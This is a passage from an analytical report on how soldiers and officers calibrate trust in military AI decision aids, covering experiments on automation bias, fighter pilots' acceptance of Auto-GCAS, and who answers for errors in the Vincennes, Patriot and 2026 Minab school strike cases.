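In two other studies, published by Holbrook, Holman and colleagues in 2024, civilian participants on a simulated drone mission judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian and whether to fire. A robot then gave a random opinion. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decision in most cases, and its advice cut their accuracy by about 20%.

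Worthless advice can make a person much less accurate. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time alone. Random advice will disagree with that person in half of all cases, and the person will have been right in 70% of those. If the person gives way in 60% of disagreements, 21 of every 100 answers will change from right to wrong and only 9 from wrong to right. Accuracy will fall from 70% to 58%, or by about a sixth.

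Trainee officers in Australia largely ignored AI labels when deciding whether to shoot in a simulated task. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, had 81 of them play a gunner protecting a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. Each watched 12 video clips in which a stranger appeared, and had to shoot or hold fire. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had no labels, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that names objects on a screen.

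The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often participants decided correctly. After a first round with 54 participants, the researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 other people. Accuracy fell from 78% to 69%, but the labels still had no significant effect.

Some of the clips were hard enough for help to be valuable. In the researchers' statistical model, a participant watching a clear clip of a stranger in military dress had a 94% chance of deciding correctly when the stranger held a rifle, but only a 32% chance when the stranger held an oddly shaped camera. At that rate, most participants would have shot the person with the camera. The model estimates one average effect of labels for each set of clips, so it can't show whether correct labels helped with the camera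 clips specifically.

With only 27 participants, the experiment was also too small to rule out large effects. In the blurred clips, participants had an estimated 87% chance of deciding correctly about the rifle when the screen showed a wrong label and a 70% chance when it showed no label. Even that 17-point gap could be due to chance.

Participants were overwhelmingly confident in their decisions, including the wrong ones. They were more confident about the blurred clips than the clear ones, although they did worse on them. Using an aid well requires comparing it with one's own judgment, so a soldier who knows exactly how often the aid is right can still use it badly by overrating their own eyesight. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who got every practice round right changed their answers 18% of the time, and those who got none right did so more than 25% of the time after AI advice.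 That difference is small for groups so far apart in their practice scores.

The Australian researchers had warned participants that the labels could be wrong. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an article on the same experiment, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that this warning may have led some people to disregard the labels altogether. They also point out that people tend to trust what they see over information from an unfamiliar machine. On either explanation, people's disregard for the labels had little to do with how accurate the labels were. Users who are told that an aid makes mistakes, but not how many or when, have no basis for deciding when to follow it.

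### When civilians may die

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, has the largest military sample of these experiments. The researchers built a close replica of an AI decision support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion," especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (quoted in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026).

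*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study that Shereshevsky ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, but more detailed information eliminated the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, which many legal scholars had assumed would make human approval a formality. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

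It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence when more civilians may die, whatever its source. But participants became more reluctant to accept the software's information than the officers', which suggests aversion to the software. Whether that was a mistake depends on which source was more reliable. In 2024, human analysts were much better than Maven at identifying objects, so anyone who preferred the analysts then was well calibrated.

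People can also trust a machine less than a human and still trust it too much. Suppose intelligence officers and a program each propose 100 strikes, and 70 proposals from each source are sound. A headquarters approves 95 of the officers' proposals and 85 of the program's. It is warier of the program but has still approved at least 15 unsound strikes on the program's advice. Researchers can't detect this over-reliance just by comparing trust in the two sources. They would need to know which proposals were unsound and count how many of those the participants approved.

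The same limit applies to the effect of explanations. According to the abstract, the explanations reduced aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. If participants became better at telling good proposals from bad ones, their trust was better calibrated. But the gap between software and officers would also close if the extra detail made every proposal more persuasive.

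A reader who discussed the paper's tables in the comments on Schneier's post reported that men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, approval depended partly on factors unrelated to the software, and two officers given the same information by the same system might decide differently because one is more vengeful.

### What senior officers say they trust

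Senior American officers give similar weight to civilian deaths. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems for use in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied the systems' features, including their precision, purpose, independence and the number of civilians they would kill, which makes it possible to estimate each feature's separate effect on trust.

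| Change to the imaginary system | Average change in trust, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Moderate precision to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Shared human and machine control to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| Fewest civilian casualties to most | −0.31 |

The officers trusted more precise systems more, as calibrated users should. But international regulation raised their trust almost as much as an increase from moderate to maximum precision did, although regulation doesn't itself make a system more accurate. Regulation might lead to better testing, or reassure officers that they would not take the blame alone. Their trust did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the system, even when those countries were China and Russia.

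Officers wanted different things from testers. One wanted "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from a strike system with no human to hold accountable, and a test office could try to measure that accuracy. Another accepted that AI would be a big part of the future but wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," so no test result could fully convince that officer.

Lushenko measured how much trust officers say they have, and the West Point comparison shows that stated trust can reveal little about behavior. An officer who rates a system 2 out of 5 in a classroom may still follow it when four reports arrive at once. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow's earlier survey of cadets, which also found reluctance to hand decisions over to machines, has the same limitation.

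### Why the results conflict

The studies that gave people advice differ in who took part, what they had to decide, and whether they could check the advice.

| Experiment | Participants and task | Could participants check the advice? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Public; identify aircraft | In the easier rounds, if they had learned the task | Willingness to follow AI advice peaked at a middling background in AI |
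| *What is Human in Judgment?* | Cadets; identify aircraft | In the easier rounds, and most had learned the task | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians; identify targets and decide whether to fire | Poorly, under uncertainty | Most gave way when the robot disagreed |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Trainee officers; shoot or hold fire | Yes, by watching the clip | Labels had no significant effect |
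| *Black Box Warfare* | Military personnel; approve strikes | Only from the information supplied | Participants preferred human intelligence |

Whether people could check the system's advice for themselves explains much of the pattern. Holbrook's participants were unsure of what they had seen and deferred to the system. The Australians could watch the stranger themselves and relied on what they saw, even when it misled them. The cadets fell in between and knew the task well enough to reject most bad advice. This suggests that the greater risk for a gunner with a clear sight is ignoring a useful aid, while for an analyst with a blurred satellite image it is believing a bad one.

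But checking can't explain everything, because the Israeli participants had no way to look at the target themselves and were still wary of the software. They may have been wary because approving a strike with high collateral damage means accepting that civilians will die, whereas misnaming an aircraft in a survey harms nobody, even in imagination. Yet Holbrook's participants were also deciding whether to kill, and they deferred to the robot. They were civilians, the robot had contradicted them, and they had no human adviser to prefer. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has changed just one of them.

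The two studies also measure "aversion" differently. In the West Point study it means keeping an answer despite correct advice to change it, while in the Israeli study it means approving fewer strikes when the information comes from software. An officer could do one without the other, for example by accepting every correction about aircraft but wanting a human source before a strike. So both studies can be right, even though one found that a small share of people followed wrong advice and the other found no automation bias.

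Half the advice in the aircraft experiments was also wrong, a far higher share than there should be in any system that armed forces field. In Holbrook's studies, the robot's advice was random. A useful aid is right most of the time, and Zerilli and colleagues expect people to stop checking an aid that reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An experiment with so much bad advice may therefore make participants look more vigilant than they would be at work.

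A more reliable aid can be safer even if its users are more likely to follow its wrong advice. Suppose cadets use an aid that is wrong half the time and follow 8% of its wrong advice, which leads to 4 errors per 100 decisions. A second crew has an aid that is wrong only 2% of the time, but after months without trouble the crew follows 90% of its wrong advice, which leads to 1.8 errors per 100. The second crew is much more prone to automation bias, but that bias causes less than half as many errors. If an enemy finds a way to raise the second aid's error rate to 20%, however, the crew will make 18 errors per 100 until someone notices.

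A commander needs to know how often a system is wrong and how often its users accept its errors. Testers can measure the error rate from images alone, but to measure how often users accept errors, they have to watch people who have used the system long enough to form habits.

### Hundreds of decisions a day

Participants in the aircraft experiments made ten decisions, most of them with help available, and the Australians made twelve. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey. In Shereshevsky's example, a human-led process might identify 100 targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day. Maven reportedly helped to produce about 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran campaign.

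None of the studies shows what happens to people's judgment after hours of reviewing recommendations. Suppose an operator reviews 200 recommendations in a shift, with 20 wrong ones spread evenly through it. If the operator catches 90% of the errors in the first half of the shift and 50% in the second, the operator will miss six. A test of the first ten recommendations would predict only two. Lushenko notes that his survey didn't reproduce the limited sleep and anxiety of a crisis, and no laboratory can fully reproduce the fear of being shelled.

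Researchers also disagree about what happened in the war that prompted much of this work. Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza campaign, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post. The passage also cites reports that many operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could review 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with about 771 shifts at ten minutes a name.

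*What is Human in Judgment?* disputes part of that account. It argues that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. The Israeli experiment can't settle the matter because its participants knew that researchers were studying their decisions, and the aversion they showed may not have lasted if they had faced a quota or a queue of names.

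The experiments also leave out a common form of automation bias, in which people fail to notice what the machine has missed. Participants in the aircraft experiments always gave their own answer before they saw any advice. This made it easy to measure whether advice changed their minds, but it also forced them to look at every aircraft. A gunner with the imaginary aid may look only at vehicles it has flagged. That gunner might reject every false label in a survey and still overlook every tank the aid missed.

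Participants also did not have time to learn from the machine's mistakes. They received feedback during practice, before they saw any advice, but no feedback in the main rounds of the aircraft experiments. An operator who sees an aid mistake three trucks for tanks may distrust it for weeks, even in conditions where it works well. Lushenko cites research in which users' high initial trust fell as they encountered errors. Sessions of about 20 minutes were also too short to test whether people lose the skill they need to check the machine over months of use. Dobos and colleagues describe the fear of "moral deskilling," in which soldiers who leave hard decisions to software become worse at making them.

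Finally, each participant decided alone, whereas a strike recommendation usually passes through several people. Four reviewers may catch an error that one would miss, or each may check less carefully because three others will also look. Reviewers may also be following orders. If a headquarters tells its staff to approve any target with a confidence score above 90%, an officer who would have doubted the score in a survey will probably approve the target anyway. The West Point study would attribute the resulting errors to the commanders who wrote the procedure, and it suggests testing such procedures on whole teams in a laboratory.

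## What improves users' judgment of a system's reliability

Armed forces could try to make operators better judges of a system by giving them experience with it, telling them its test results, changing its display or training them. Fighter pilots' use of an automatic rescue system shows how much experience can help.

### F-16 pilots and automatic rescue

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over when an F-16 is about to hit the ground. The pilot may have blacked out or lost track of which way is up. The system levels the wings, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. It uses fixed rules rather than a trained model, but pilots have had to decide since 2014 whether to leave it switched on.

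Before then, the system met "fierce resistance" from pilots, according to ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation from a society of air accident investigators. Its designers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision came last because pilots can switch the system off. If half of them did, a version that could prevent 98% of crashes would prevent only 49%, fewer than a version that could prevent 90% and that everyone left on.

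Needless takeovers are a serious problem for a system that takes control from pilots to prevent crashes, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet flies 200,000 hours a year and, without the system, two pilots would hit the ground. If the system takes over needlessly once every 20,000 hours, it will interrupt ten pilots for every two it saves.

To learn which automatic recoveries pilots would consider needless, engineers had them fly toward terrain and pull up when they reached the limit of their comfort. This gave a "nuisance budget," the time between when a recovery stops being annoying and when it can last clear the ground. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that avoiding false alarms did the most to earn their trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests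 and its use of a familiar maneuver.

The system entered the F-16 fleet in September 2014. AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* quotes Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who worked on it, describing "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks. Skoog had an interest in its success, but the timing is still informative, because a few weeks of flying can show a pilot that the system doesn't get in the way but not much about how often it would prevent a crash. ASASI's slides, which the Air Force cleared in 2017, list only four confirmed saves.

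Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots and concluded that their trust in the system was generally appropriate. The lives it had saved strengthened that trust, though pilots kept a healthy skepticism. Pilots said activations had not hurt the system's reputation. But activations include rescues as well as needless takeovers, so this doesn't show that pilots forgive the needless ones, and the test pilots' answers suggest they might not. Pilots also blamed hardware for the system's faults, which would protect their trust in the software whether or not the software deserved it.

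An F-16 pilot gets better feedback than most users of military AI. After the system takes control of the jet, a conscious pilot can often see how close the ground was. A gunner who fires on a vehicle that the hypothetical target-recognition aid labeled a tank may never find out what the vehicle was.

Even so, flight tests showed that pilots were wrong about when they should be able to override the system. They had insisted on having final authority, so the test team at first let them override it at any time. NLR, a Dutch aerospace research center, quotes Skoog as saying that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. Pilots could not safely have learned this from experience.

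### Reliance can change while reported trust does not

What people say in interviews about their trust may differ from what they do. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked 80 people, recruited online, to judge whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares. After each answer, an automated aid gave its own answer, and participants could switch to it. Over 300 pictures, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

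Participants rated their trust every ten pictures, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. Their reliance on the aid did change with its reliability. When the aid disagreed with them, the rate at which they switched to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 pictures as the aid improved, and fell by about 3 points per block as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

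The adjustment was also far too small. With two possible answers, an aid that is right 50% of the time is worthless. Reliance changed by only about 10 to 15 points over the whole experiment, while the aid went from worthless to perfect or the reverse.

Participants may have judged the aid partly by how often it agreed with them. Someone who is right 75% of the time alone will agree with a worthless aid on half the pictures and with a perfect one on 75%. Someone who is guessing will agree with either aid half the time, and so learn nothing about it. Users therefore need some skill at a task to judge how well a machine does it. Even skilled users can be misled if smoke makes them and the machine mistake the same trucks for tanks.

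This means that a questionnaire used in Plummer's proposed operator trust assessment could miss a system's decline even as crews began to ignore the system. Logs of how often crews reject its advice might show the decline sooner.

### Telling users the false alarm rate

Testers could also tell operators what they have measured. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university, who searched sonar images for mines. An aid drew a box around anything it identified as a mine. It was right on 83% of images at both of its settings, but one setting raised more false alarms and the other missed more mines. The researchers told one group the false alarm rate before each set of images but did not tell the other group.

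The informed group trusted the aid more than the uninformed group did. Its members kept about the same threshold for reporting a mine at both settings, while the uninformed group reported mines more readily when the aid raised more false alarms. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects.

It isn't clear that higher trust was an improvement. After some practice, participants were right 84% of the time without the aid, and 81% or 82% of the time with it. In the script as printed, the researchers also said that the setting with more false alarms might detect fewer mines, when it actually detected more. If this isn't a misprint, it may help explain why disclosure didn't improve detection.

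Which statistic users are given may also matter. Participants learned how often the aid would draw a box when there was no mine. An operator looking at a box needs to know how likely it is to contain a mine, which also depends on how common mines are. The table shows this likelihood, calculated from the aid's error rates.

| | Setting with fewer false alarms | Setting with more false alarms |
|---|---|---|
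| Mine-free images in which the aid draws a box | 12% | 24% |
| Mines that the aid misses | 22% | 10% |
| Boxes that are right if half the images contain a mine, as in the experiment | 87% | 79% |
| Boxes that are right if one image in 100 contains a mine | 6% | 4% |

The share of boxes that are right depends on how many images contain mines. An operator who hears "12% false alarms" could easily conclude that 88% of boxes are right, which is almost true in the experiment. But in a sea where one image in 100 contains a mine, about 15 of every 16 boxes would be wrong.

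### Showing the reasoning or the confidence

A display can help users check individual recommendations. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, the display also showed how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account.

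When the aid displayed its reasoning, participants accepted 91% of its correct advice, up from 86%. They also decided about a second faster and reported less workload. But their rejection of wrong advice barely changed, rising from 72% to 73%. In 100 missions, that amounts to about four more right decisions, nearly all from accepting good advice. Participants still followed the aid in about 7 of the 25 missions where it was wrong.

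Users could have caught more of the aid's errors. For instance, when the aid failed to account for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from its chart but still visible on the map. Showing an aid's reasoning helps only if the user compares it with other information, and it can also make the advice more persuasive. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more explanation made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

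About half the participants also saw a label saying that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. Advice labeled "highly" confident was right 90% of the time and advice labeled "somewhat" confident 60%, and participants knew this. Yet those who saw the labels did no better overall than those who didn't. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was "somewhat" confident and 64% when it was "highly" confident, but the lower label also made them reject more correct advice. The labels changed how willing participants were to agree with the aid but didn't help them tell which advice was wrong.

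Confidence figures may work better for people who know the job. In an older experiment that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less prone to automation bias when they saw the system's changing confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. However, many rejected all low-confidence advice, even when it was right. Such displays also depend on accurate figures, and the Air Force's experimental targeting program reported confidence that was too high.

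A useful display can also change how people work. Auto-GCAS shows two arrowheads that move toward each other as the system gets closer to taking over. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrowheads helped them anticipate a takeover. But a pilot who can see how much margin is left can fly closer to the ground, and Ho and colleagues found that the arrowheads could change how operational pilots fly.

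### Tired operators

Lack of sleep can weaken an operator's judgment without reducing the number of targets found. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied 36 active-duty personnel formally trained to find undersea threats. The participants stayed awake for about 24 hours and searched sonar scans in four sessions, three of them with an aid that circled possible targets.

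With the aid, operators found 79% of the main targets when rested and 78% after a night without sleep. But their confidence ratings became less reliable for telling real targets from false alarms. If one of each were picked from an operator's list, the operator would have rated the real target higher about 75% of the time when rested (counting ties as half) and about 70% by the next morning. The drop matters because the navy uses these ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat.

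The operators also trusted the aid less as the night went on, although it performed the same way throughout. Evaluators who survey users at the end of a long exercise could therefore conclude that a system had become worse when only its users had changed.

Fatigue may not be the whole explanation, because operators were always tested tired last, after they had seen more of the aid's false alarms. The experiment also cannot show that the aid kept detection steady, because nobody worked without it while tired. Rested operators found about 79% of the targets with or without it.

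### What training could add

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, want operators to learn about their own behavior as well as the machine's limits, because people often take more risks with technology they believe is safe. Drivers with anti-lock brakes, for example, drove faster and closer to the car in front. The paper recommends introducing AI gradually through training and monitoring operators' performance along with the system's. It draws mainly on lessons from aviation and road safety, not on experiments with military AI.

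Aviation also offers a model for maintaining the skills users need to check a machine. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, American regulators tell pilots to keep practicing manual flight and checking whether automated outputs are reasonable. Gunners could similarly practice identifying some vehicles unaided each week.

Training can also give gunners the right answers, which they usually don't get in combat. A unit could show each gunner 20 recorded sightings in smoke, with the aid's label on each, and then reveal what the vehicle was. If the aid is right 60% of the time in smoke, about 95% of gunners will see it get 15 or fewer correct. If it is right 90% of the time, about 96% will see it get 16 or more correct. So an hour in a classroom could teach a gunner to tell a good aid from a poor one, which might otherwise take months in the field.

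Users who know how often an aid fails can still miss a particular failure. Tatasciore's participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, yet they accepted more than a quarter of its wrong advice. Training should therefore also give users practice finding the evidence that exposes an error, such as the missing rain symbol.

These experiments all used aids whose answers researchers could mark right or wrong. For a language model that summarizes reports, an instructor could plant errors in the summaries. One summary might leave out the only report of enemy bridging equipment, and another might invent a unit. Staff officers would check the summaries against the original reports within a time limit, and the instructor would count the errors they caught and the accurate summaries they wrongly rejected. Without that second count, officers could score well by rejecting every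 summary.

### From a test report to a gunner

A test report doesn't help a gunner much unless someone turns its findings into advice about the current mission. In the valley where one vehicle in ten is a tank, that advice might look like this.

| What the testers report | What the gunner needs to hear |
|---|---|
| The aid labels 90% of vehicles correctly in clear air and 60% in smoke | Ignore its labels in smoke |
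| In clear air, it wrongly flags 10% of vehicles that are not tanks | Half of its "tank" labels in this valley will be wrong, so check each one |
| In clear air, it misses 10% of tanks | Keep searching the vehicles it has not flagged |
| The tests included no snow | Nobody knows how well it works in snow |
| The tests covered version 7 | If the screen says version 8, ask for new figures |

Testers alone can't write the advice in the right-hand column. They need an intelligence officer's estimate of how many tanks are in the valley, and someone has to revise the advice when the estimate or the software changes. RUSI similarly argues that educating users is not enough, and that trust at the level of the whole organization is harder to get right. Soldiers may at least be receptive to the advice, since the West Point cadets paid more attention than the public to whether a system had been extensively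 tested.

The most urgent warnings should appear on the aid's screen as well as in a briefing, because a gunner may forget a figure from last month's course. If the labels are too poor to use, it is safer to hide them, as in the engineers' assurance case, than to ask a tired gunner to ignore them.

Even the best training will leave some gaps in users' judgment. A gunner can't check a vehicle that is out of sight, and a course can't reveal very rare errors or prepare anyone for a fault introduced by a later update. Testers and engineers still have to find those errors and faults.

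Training cannot make up for too little sleep or time either. A commander who wants 1,000 proposed targets carefully reviewed by morning needs more reviewers or fewer targets.

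## Who answers for an AI system's errors

Suppose the commander gets the 1,000 targets reviewed by morning with too few reviewers, and one of the targets struck turns out to be a school. Different people may have judged the software fit for this work, decided how many reviewers would check its output, and approved the strike. A simple principle is that whoever judges a system fit for use should answer for that judgment. People who may have to explain a decision in public, or lose their job over it, have a reason to look for missing tests before they approve a system.

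An official can answer for a judgment without taking the blame for every error. An official who approves an aid that is wrong 2% of the time has accepted about 20 errors in 1,000 uses, so 20 errors in that many uses don't show that the approval was careless. It was careless if nobody had measured the error rate, or if the official knew the rate was measured in clear weather but approved the aid for use in smoke. Only an investigation can determine whether the approval was careless.

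### USS Vincennes, 1988

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship's Aegis system tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings show an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. Aegis did not label the aircraft an airliner, but it gave the crew the data they needed to identify it as one.

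The crew came to believe that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving toward them. One operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to the airfield and had picked up another aircraft. Others called out falling altitudes. The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire after hearing of a possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on board the plane.

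The Navy's inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. It attributed the mistake to stress and to a crew that fitted the data to the attack they expected. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), later investigations also blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But the ship's large displays did not show altitude, a design chosen by people who were not aboard. An operator had to read the altitude from a small screen and compare successive figures to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

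The Pentagon considered a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defense but decided against it. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability. The official account blamed the crew, but the Navy punished nobody, and nobody had to answer for approving the display.

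### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On March 23, 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew fired, killing both airmen. Clark and McLemore recount that another battery targeted an American F-16 the next day, and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery's radar with a missile. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system falsely detected a ballistic missile.

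The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado's loss, published in 2004, found several causes, each of which traces back to a different group:

- Patriot's criteria for recognizing an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world, when they could have covered only those Iraq was known to have.
- The battery was still waiting for communications equipment, so it could not easily check with anyone else.
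- The crew's training had focused on generic threats and not on spotting false alarms.
- The Tornado's own identification equipment had probably failed.

The inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. That is much longer than the ten seconds Americans for Responsible Innovation gives, but still too short to discover that the criteria were too broad.

A Defense Science Board task force added in 2005 that the military had seen Patriot identify friendly aircraft poorly in many training exercises and had not fixed the problem. This is the clearest failure of the principle in any of the three cases, because people with the authority to act had evidence against the system before the war and deployed it anyway. The Army does not appear to have punished any of them, or the crews.

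### The school in Minab, 2026

Only a few facts about the strike in Minab, in southern Iran, are firmly established. On February 28, the first day of the war, two US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to a UN fact-finding mission. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that the mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children. Other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the strike was a war crime, a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior US officials have confirmed that Maven helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign.

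The Pentagon has not published its findings, so accounts of how the school became a target come mainly from unnamed officials. In all these accounts, the military's record of the site was out of date. The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed that the site had since gained separating walls, its own entrances and a playground, but the main targeting database still listed it as a military facility.

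Early reports blamed people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former officials and others who said analysts had missed the changes or failed to record them. The site had probably been on a list the military had built over decades. According to Futurism, the New York Times reported that officers at US Central Command had used old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that the strike was ultimately "human error," although the military was still investigating whether AI had contributed.

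There may also have been warnings. In a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a person familiar with the strike described "some confusion on why it was on the target list." The Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noticed the changes years earlier, but that others had missed the analyst's note. The Decoder's summary of that report adds that the military's systems did not share the information.

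In September, Bloomberg described a larger role for the software, citing people who had taken part in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes, they said Maven had included the site among its recommended targets and some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which draws on the same reporting, describes outdated intelligence passing through one stage after another.

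The March and September accounts are compatible. People could have left the record uncorrected, software could have turned it into a recommendation, and reviewers could have approved it too quickly. Albergotti suggests that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it could have compared satellite images or found the school online. That would be true of a tool instructed to make those checks, but one that just draws on the targeting database will repeat the database's mistakes, and do so faster.

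Nobody outside the inquiry can yet say how much the software mattered. If the site had been on the list for decades, a slower headquarters might have struck it too. But a reviewer with an hour to spare might have noticed the playground. Records could help settle this if they show how long each reviewer spent on the site, which images they opened, and whether Maven displayed the age of its data.

The companies have said little that would help. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Software that passes on a wrong record unchanged may be working as designed, as Aegis was. But during the campaign, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, presented it as a first in large-scale combat, in an interview that Democracy Now! replayed. A company that takes credit for a campaign's speed should expect questions about its errors. TIME's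 *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch.

Anthropic's Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. He also said the strike had not violated Anthropic's red lines, according to Iran Herald's *Use of AI for Iran school bombing doesn't violate Anthropic's 'red lines'*, republished from the Russian state broadcaster RT. One of those red lines covers fully autonomous weapons, so any strike that a person approved would not cross it, however bad the advice behind the strike.

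The inquiry into the Iran school strike began in March, and investigators have interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon held up a related review of the intelligence. Lawmakers demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a release date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the November 3 midterm elections, a plan Common Dreams covered in *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the findings were still secret. The Pentagon has not announced any punishments.

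Witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16 said that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their testimony weakens Amodei's reassurance, repeated in October by the retired general David Petraeus, that a person makes the final call. Even if someone approved the strike on the school, the inquiry has to find out whether that person could realistically have noticed the mistake.

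### Whether anyone can be responsible

Some philosophers think that advanced weapons could leave nobody to hold responsible. Andreas Matthias described this "responsibility gap" in 2004 for machines that learn. Robert Sparrow applied it to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers a weapon that chooses its own targets and wrongly kills people, and rejects each candidate for responsibility.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. He concludes that it would be wrong to use a weapon that learns and chooses its own targets, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. The programmers may have warned that it could attack the wrong target, and the more it learns for itself, the less its choices reflect their work. The commander ordered its use but could not predict or control whom it would attack. The machine can't be punished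 in any meaningful way, because it can't suffer.

The argument depends on whether a person who knowingly uses something unpredictable is responsible for what it does. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but is plainly responsible for the bite. A commander who sends out a weapon with a known error rate is in a similar position. If nobody has measured the error rate, using the weapon anyway may itself be reckless. The only remaining errors are those that no reasonable test would have revealed, and ordinary equipment sometimes fails in that way too.

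Sparrow could reply that bereaved families need someone to be responsible for the killing, not just for taking the risk. That is fair, but it applies equally to a shell that lands in the wrong street. It is more a reason for armed forces to limit risky weapons in general than to treat learning machines as a special case.

None of the three cases involved a weapon like Sparrow's. In each, people had set the criteria, designed the display, maintained the database or approved the strike. Because many people had contributed a little, each could blame someone else. Armed forces can fix this failure to assign responsibility, and it does not prove that no one could bear it.

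### What command responsibility covers

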